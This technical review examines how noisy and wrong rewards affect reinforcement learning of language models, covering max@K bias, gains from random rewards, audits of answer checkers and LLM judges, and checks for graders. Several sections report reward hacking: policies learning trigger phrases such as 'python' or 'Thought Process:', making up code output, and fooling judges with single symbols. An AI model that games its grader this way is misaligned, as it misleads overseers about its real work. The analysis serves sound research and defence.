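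Users sometimes sample several answers and keep the best, and some algorithms train for this directly by maximising the expected highest reward among $K$ answers. This objective is called max@K, or pass@K when rewards are pass or fail. Under it, noise in an answer's reward raises that answer's value, because an overestimate can become the maximum, while an underestimate is discarded whenever another answer scores higher.

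With the two equally good answers and $K = 2$, the highest observed reward averages 0.9 if at least one of the two samples is the erratic answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy picks the erratic answer with probability $p$, the objective is $1.8p - 0.9p^2$, which increases up to $p = 1$. At $p = 0.5$, its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is +0.225. Training on this objective therefore makes the erratic answer more likely, whereas the same errors made it less likely under clipping and standardization.

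A better estimator does not fix this. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, derive a baseline that keeps the max@K gradient unbiased. The usual baseline, the average over the other responses, can bias the gradient because each response's value depends on which others it competes with, so they leave out two responses at a time. In training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this reduced gradient variance by 77.4 per cent on average compared with an earlier estimator without such a baseline. But the estimator is unbiased for the highest *observed* reward, an objective that noise has already changed.

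Random pass/fail errors cause a different problem by weakening the training signal. If the grader accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and all right ones, a prompt that the model never solves still has an 83 per cent chance of at least one pass in eight tries. A right answer can then add little, and the slope of pass@8 with respect to the success probability drops to 17 per cent of its clean value, compared with 80 per cent for a single try. Hard prompts, which pass@K is meant to emphasise, lose the most.

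Risk-averse objectives have the opposite bias to max@K. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus 0.1 times its variance. The erratic answer's errors have a variance of 9, so the objective is $-0.9p$, and its gradient at $p = 0.5$ is −0.225. The variance here comes only from the grading, whereas avoiding variance makes sense if the outcomes themselves are uncertain.

### Gains from random rewards

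Random rewards can test for these biases. If every response gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, the reward is a constant 0.5 plus zero-mean noise, so the expected policy gradient is zero for any policy. Yet Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on such rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

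The share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code without running it rose from 65 per cent to over 90. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing. The size of the effect has also varied. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, listed gains of 15.8 points from random rewards and 24.6 from correct ones in an early account for Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

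Standardization cannot explain the gain. A coin-flip reward doesn't depend on the response, so every response in a group has the same expected advantage. Since the advantages add up to zero, that expectation is zero. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the expected gradient is zero before clipping, even if a different model wrote the responses.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to ratio clipping. Their slides report that when they removed it, performance became more erratic and showed little or no improvement on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model and largely the same settings but found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also measured clipping on at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in this model, and calculated that the unclipped part of the objective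 is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio does not rule out clipping as the cause, because it compares only average absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction from step to step and averages out, while the correction from clipping has a consistent direction. Even at one-seventeenth the size, the correction could still have the larger total effect over hundreds of steps. The contradictory experiments are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that results vary too much between runs for a handful of runs to identify the cause.

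Oertell and colleagues compared algorithms on the same kind of model, using random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other responses as its baseline, and with REBEL, which fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward by least squares. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. This supports the view that the algorithm matters, but the dependence on the seed is evidence against a bias towards better answers.

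### Why only some models gain

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data contained problems from the MATH-500 test. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems correctly. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rates dropped to 0 and 2 per cent.

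They then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, coin-toss rewards gave at most marginal and unstable gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. The correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers, so they differed from the coin-toss rewards in more than accuracy.

Much of the apparent learning on MATH-500 may also be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly lowers the Qwen base models' scores, and that training mostly restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 per cent for this model from a prompt of meaningless placeholder text, without any training. Memorised answers and a bad prompt explain why the scores were easy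 to raise, but not what in the training raised them. Wu and colleagues also rely on clipping to explain that.

Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination is the whole story. A Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also improved under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much, although it may have seen the test too. They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ responses are right, they define the damage as the total advantage that right answers lose compared with correct grading, and show that it averages

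$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

But random rewards give right answers a total advantage of zero on average, so this expression is the total advantage that correct rewards would have given them. It measures a forgone benefit and does not show why accuracy should rise. It is also symmetric, so with 16 responses the expected damage is 1.75 whether a model gets 14 right or 2 right. Chen and colleagues add that false positives make up a smaller share of the damage in stronger models, but this does not produce a gain either.

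Mao and colleagues tested the explanation by training two versions of OLMo-2, with seven billion parameters, on identical responses and identical random rewards. One version came from the end of its first stage of pre-training, the other from shortly after the start of a second stage with more mathematics. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems. Each row summarises 16 runs of 500 updates:

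| Model that wrote the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot be the only cause. The gains were also very uneven across runs. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

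This pattern fits random movement better than a steady bias. Mao and colleagues point out that accuracy, like the return, is a curved function of the parameters, so variance alone can change its average. A model at 13.5 per cent accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. If it already has the skill and needs only a small change to use it, some random walks will make that change.

But the gains were unreliable. In a separate set of runs on the models' own responses, the average change at 12 second-stage checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. At the best checkpoint, four of the eight runs produced most of the gain.

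The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Random updates apparently improve mathematical reasoning only when they act on something like it.

Experiments that flip the grader's verdicts therefore need a comparison run with purely random rewards, on the same model and prompts, to show how much of any accuracy gain comes from the grader.

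### Noise added on purpose

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, add zero-mean noise to exact rewards in order to speed up training. Before standardizing, they add a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, or Gaussian noise of about the same size ($\sigma \approx 0.029$), to each reward. With this noise, several models were at least as accurate after about 1,000 steps as they were after 9,000 steps of ordinary GRPO. The final scores for Qwen2.5-7B models were higher too:

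| Algorithm | Test | Exact rewards | With Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 89.07% | 90.76% |
| GRPO | MATH | 48.01% | 52.55% |
| GRPO | Geometry3K (problems with diagrams) | 43.10% | 44.67% |
| DAPO | GSM8K | 87.52% | 89.34% |
| Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | 86.13% | 87.69% |
| REINFORCE++ | GSM8K | 86.25% | 87.96% |

A natural explanation is tied groups, in which all $G$ responses get the same reward and provide GRPO with no learning signal. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability of a tie for pass/fail rewards as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that a response passes. For groups of eight, this is 0.8 per cent at $p = 0.5$ and 43 per cent at $p = 0.9$, so ties become common as the model improves.

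Noise breaks ties between rewards, and standardization then enlarges the tiny differences. Eight right answers with rewards between 0.95 and 1.05 get advantages as large as those in a group with real differences. These advantages average zero for every response, so they add random movement to the model's updates without favoring better answers. In groups with both right and wrong answers, noise this small hardly changes the advantages.

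In support of this explanation, adding noise made no visible difference when Wei and colleagues used a reward model with continuous scores, which rarely tie. Two other results count against it. Standardization enlarges the noise in a tied group to the same size whatever its original scale, so noise of ±0.01 should have helped as much as ±0.05, but it helped much less. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages in a tied group are only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in an evenly split group, yet it gained 1.56 points, almost as much as GRPO.

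DAPO should be informative because it discards tied groups. If its filter is applied to the exact rewards, no tied groups remain for the noise to affect, and the gain of 1.82 points must have another cause. If the filter is applied to the noisy rewards, there are no ties and it discards nothing.

Chance may account for part of the gains on GSM8K. The test has 1,319 problems, so a score near 89 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 points, not counting variation between training runs. The gain on MATH and the reported saving in steps are larger. Adding noise only to tied groups in one run, and only to the other groups in a second run, would show where the benefit comes from.

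The theory in *ReDit* does not resolve the question. Its proof that the gradient stays unbiased leaves out the standardization that the experiments used. To explain the speed, Wei and colleagues cite a theorem that learning is slow when the rewards of different responses vary too little, and they add $\sigma^2$ to that variance. But the theorem concerns real differences between responses. Independent noise makes the observed rewards vary more without making one response better than another on average.

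### Variants that keep the guarantee

The guarantee holds if nothing that multiplies a response's reward depends on that reward's error. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, is safe because it shrinks the expected gradient without changing its direction. RLOO changes neither the size nor the direction of the expected gradient.

To standardize step sizes, a program can divide by a fixed number or by a standard deviation from earlier batches. Errors in the current batch don't affect either divisor, so the errors still cancel on average.

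GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. The update stays linear in the reward, so zero-mean noise still averages out. However, the average update is not the gradient of the expected return, even when rewards are exact. Noise does not simply average out when the algorithm discards tied groups and samples replacements, because reward errors then affect which prompts stay in the batch.

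Ratio clipping has no effect if the program takes only one gradient step per batch, because every ratio is then 1. Mao and colleagues point out that this is true only if the program computes the old and new probabilities in the same way. If it takes the old probabilities from separate generation software, they may differ slightly from the new ones.

Zero-mean reward noise leaves the average update of plain gradient ascent exactly unchanged. The same is nearly true of Adam when its running average covers many gradients, except that the noise shortens its steps, more for some parameters than for others. In REBEL, the noise averages to zero in each gradient of the least-squares loss because that gradient is linear in the rewards.

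Removing clipping while still taking several steps per batch restores linearity in the rewards, but it is riskier because it also removes the protection against very large updates. When Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps. Around step 150 the gradients exploded and the accuracy collapsed. Taking one step per batch avoids the bias without removing clipping, but it requires generating new responses for every update.

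## Measured errors of real graders

An algorithm that is linear in the rewards gives an unbiased gradient only if the grader's errors don't favour some responses over others. A pass/fail grader's errors never average to zero for a given answer, but they preserve the direction of each prompt's expected gradient if the error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. Audits of real graders show that error rates also vary with the answer's form, the question's difficulty and the model that wrote the response.

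### Ten gradings of one answer

Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0.5. A human marker grades it ten times, forgetting it in between, and gives it 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. A trained reward model gives it 0.8 all ten times. After one grading, both errors are +0.3. After ten, the marker's average is 0.51 and the reward model's is still 0.8.

Across many different answers, the two graders' errors can have the same average and the same spread, so only regrading the same answer reveals the difference. Many graders have both kinds of error, such as a language-model judge whose verdicts vary around a wrong average. If the fixed part has variance $\sigma_{\text{fixed}}^2$ and the fresh part $\sigma_{\text{fresh}}^2$, averaging $n$ gradings leaves an expected squared error of

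$$\sigma_{\text{fixed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{fresh}}^2}{n}$$

The harm that fixed errors do in training depends on how many different answers the policy gives. Suppose it picks among $N$ answers with equal probability, and each answer has its own fixed error, drawn independently with variance $\sigma^2$. In a batch of $K$ rollouts, these errors add an expected squared error to the gradient of about

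$$\sigma^2 F\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $F$ is the mean squared length of the score. Fresh errors would add only the $1/K$ part. If $N$ is very large, fixed errors are therefore almost as harmless as fresh ones.

A program that grades responses checks only the final answer, which many responses share, and its mistakes come from rules that apply to many answers at once. The relevant $N$ is therefore closer to the number of answer forms than to the number of responses, which is enormous because language models rarely write the same response twice. More rollouts cannot remove the resulting bias, as Timor and colleagues prove for any reward error whose average depends on the action.

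### The direction of errors

Answer-checking programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common checkers on mathematics problems. It used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, after comparing them with human judgements on 1,000 examples. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on a harder set of problems. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47 per cent of correct answers.

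*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5 per cent were right. An answer counted as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common causes of wrong rejections were words in the answer, formatting, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that were rejected. The 226,000 came from about a million responses by one model, so if most of the rest were right and passed, this rate was nearer 10 per cent.

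Unit tests err in the other direction, because a program can pass them and still fail on inputs they don't cover. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for the MBPP programming exercises accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a more extensive set of tests rejected, though on inspection only about half of these were wrong. A deliberate attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. This figure measures how often an exploitable gap exists, so it should not be read as the rate at which an ordinary policy would find one.

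Language-model judges are usually too lenient. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones, so its $J$ was 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same test and had a $J$ of 0.90. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

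Judges' mistakes can also be very easy to trigger. Responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Dependence on form and difficulty

Xin measured false negatives for each form of answer by rewriting known correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on almost half of them. In its default configuration, this library rejected 37.2 per cent of answers with altered spacing or punctuation and 37.5 per cent of sets, but none of 2,062 unreduced fractions. Its error rate therefore depends on the form of the answer. Real responses contain these forms in different proportions from the test set, so the overall percentages don't predict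 the error rate in training.

The effect of a grading error also depends on whether the policy can avoid the form that triggers it. If the grader fails a right answer because of a full stop, the policy can learn to leave the full stop out, which does no harm to its mathematics. But if the grader fails right answers written as sets, the policy can't avoid the error when a question asks for a set. It then gets little or no signal from such questions, however many times it answers them.

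Graders' error rates can also depend on a problem's difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges without a reference answer rejected 49.0 per cent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. Errors like these give hard problems less weight in training, even if each problem's gradient points in the correct direction.

### Correlation within a prompt

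The eight or so responses to one prompt often end in the same form, so a checker is likely to make the same mistake on all of them. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors on responses to the same prompt, from nearly 25,000 groups of eight by a small Qwen model. For the purpose of measuring an error rate, each group is then worth

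$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.7$$

independent responses. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

The errors could still be independent once the prompt is known. Suppose a checker never errs on half of the prompts and errs independently on 50 per cent of the responses to the rest. Pooling all prompts then gives a correlation of 0.33, only because the prompts differ in error rate. Xin gives the same warning about shared difficulty. The estimate also uses the checkers' own verdicts rather than the human labels collected for part of the sample, which makes it hard to separate the checkers' mistakes from the model's.

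When a checker rejects every right answer in a group, all the rewards are zero and GRPO gets no signal from that prompt. Xu and colleagues found this to be common early in training. Their checker found no right answer for 50 per cent of prompts, compared with 35 per cent for their language-model graders. These false negatives waste rollouts but do not push the policy towards wrong answers.

### Drift as the policy changes

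Huang and colleagues found that checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, partly because only these models solved problems whose answers are complicated to write down. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers rejected by the judges without reference answers fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing the responses became stronger. If a judge rejects 17 per cent of wrong answers, $J$ is positive only if it accepts more than 83 per cent of right answers.

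Both results compare different models, so they only suggest what happens to one model during training. Xu and colleagues tracked errors within training runs. On average, about 20 per cent of rollouts were false negatives, and the share of prompts with at least one false negative rose to 46.7 per cent for one model and 50.5 per cent for another. They attribute the rise to the models trying more varied formats. But this share is cumulative, so it would rise even if the error rate stayed constant.

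### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with errors that depend on the response by deliberately corrupting an exact grader. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 further problems.

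| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects responses with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
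| Rejects responses without a displayed formula | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts responses containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and false negatives that depended on format mostly lowered scores by a few points. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every response in English, so almost no correct answers passed at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

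False positives tied to a feature of the response did far more harm. When the grader accepted answers within a set margin of error, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Almost every response then passed, so training could hardly raise the reward further, and accuracy levelled off.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under exact grading, of the responses that contain it. They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one run for each. Four of these illustrate the pattern:

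| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct work and led to a plateau. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start and faded if they were rare. With the trigger "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

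A rare trigger can fade even though every response containing it passes, because right answers pass too and compete with it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones. Consider a policy with three responses, each with its own logit: a right one with probability $g$, a wrong one that passes with probability $h$, and a wrong one that fails with probability $n$. Their condition then reduces to

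$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{g} = n\,(h - g)$$

so the accepted error gains on the right answer only if it is already more common. In a language model, a trigger can win from a lower starting frequency, because one phrase works on every problem while each right answer has to be worked out afresh. This would explain why "reason step by" won although it appeared in fewer responses than were right at the start.

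A trigger can also be harmless if the model rarely produces it at the start of training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as well as with an exact grader.

A trigger has less effect when it works unreliably. When "python" worked only 80 per cent of the time, it delayed training but no longer caused complete collapse, and at 50 per cent the models stopped exploiting it. These errors are partly random, since regrading a response can change the verdict, but their average still depends on whether the word appears, so they do not meet the zero-mean condition.

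The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right value, which halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false-positive rate. Training still ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. The sign of $J$ determines the outcome under random flips in *Rate or Fate?*, but it does not account for this result.

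The main results held across three random seeds, two other algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. The errors were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with real judges. In one case, 94 per cent of a policy's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

### Wrong labels drawn from a model's own mistakes

When a question's reference answer is wrong, the grading error is the same every time. Every right answer fails, and one particular wrong answer passes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests such labels on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the model's own wrong answers as the reference answers.

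Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong labels from an earlier experiment and found that many were right. Either the original reference gave only one of several valid answers, or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed these questions, 16.4 per cent of the total, which left 12,769 with wrong labels. A model trained only on the remaining questions scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

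The model received an average reward 149 per cent higher than with correct labels, because it already tended to make the mistakes that the incorrect labels rewarded. Its responses also became shorter. When given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the flip experiments comes from comparing different amounts of error. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of questions, which lowered the MATH-500 score by only about 4 points. Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 3 points on the same test with half of the labels wrong, and an average loss of 1.5 points across their tests with a tenth of them wrong. The models and algorithms differed, so the match is only approximate.

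The effect on $J$ also differs. On a question with a wrong label, the false-negative rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is $m$, the share of wrong answers that match the label, so $J = -m$. Reversing all verdicts on a question gives $J = -1$, which is worse. If a share $f$ of questions has wrong labels and the rest are graded exactly, the average is

$$J = 1 - f - fm$$

For $f = 0.5$ and $m = 0.5$ this is 0.25, whereas reversing verdicts on half of the questions gives zero. These values fit the results at 50 per cent, where wrong labels lowered performance by a few points but reversed verdicts stopped the model from learning.

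Average $J$ does not explain every result, however. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as labels, almost no answers matched them, so $J$ was close to zero, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This may be because GRPO strongly rewards lucky guesses, giving a single accidental match in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.9.

Wrong labels also reward the same mistake each time the question comes up, so longer training can reinforce it, whereas redrawn flips partly cancel out. A correction for random flips did not help even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate, because it assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

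An audit of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries, found errors in 372 of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original questions than after training on the corrected ones.

### What an audit can predict

Audits measure a grader's error rate on a fixed set of responses, but training changes the responses, so the error rate can change too. Huang and colleagues added a small language-model judge to re-examine answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, which raised a policy's average score from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent. Fine-tuning the judge made it more accurate on fixed responses, but the policy trained with it reached only 55.6 per cent at its best. That policy had learned to write patterns that the judge wrongly accepted.

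An audit can also make a grader look more dangerous than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that the false positives *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found in a set of unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. They also report that the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

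Finding wrong answers that the grader accepted requires an audit with an independent judgement of correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the grader's verdicts and the policy's own data can determine whether some accepted answers are wrong. The training log would be identical if those answers were right, because the grader would give the same verdicts.

### Checks for a working grader

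A practitioner can start by grading a few hundred responses ten times each. The variation among the verdicts on each response measures the part of the error that changes from one grading to the next. If the verdicts never change, any error repeats every time, and paying for repeated gradings is pointless. Regrading alone cannot show whether a response's average verdict is right.

The next step is to have people or a much better grader label a sample, and to compare the average error across types of response. Responses can be grouped by format, length, language, topic and difficulty, with right and wrong answers kept separate. With 400 right answers of each type and a false-negative rate near 10 per cent, a difference of about 4 points is twice its standard error. This calculation assumes one response per prompt. If errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.53, 400 responses from 50 prompts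 give only about as much information as 85 independent ones.

Comparing types can miss a feature that nobody thought to list. A more direct check is to estimate the bias in the gradient by multiplying each labelled response's error by its score vector and averaging the products. The practitioner does this separately for two halves of the sample that share no prompts. The expected dot product of the two averages is zero if there is no bias and positive otherwise. Random flips also produce a bias, but it points directly against the true gradient, which the practitioner can estimate from the same labels.

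Empty answers, single symbols and stock opening phrases are also worth testing on a language-model judge, since an ordinary sample may contain none of them.

All of these checks need repeating late in training, on responses from the current policy. Accepted responses are especially worth checking, because a policy that has learned to use a trigger will produce many of them. If 3 per cent of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 100 of them has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong response. It is also a warning sign if the training reward rises while accuracy on the labelled sample stays flat.

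If the policy has found a trigger, occasional exact grading can limit the damage. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed when the exact grader was used at every tenth step, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.
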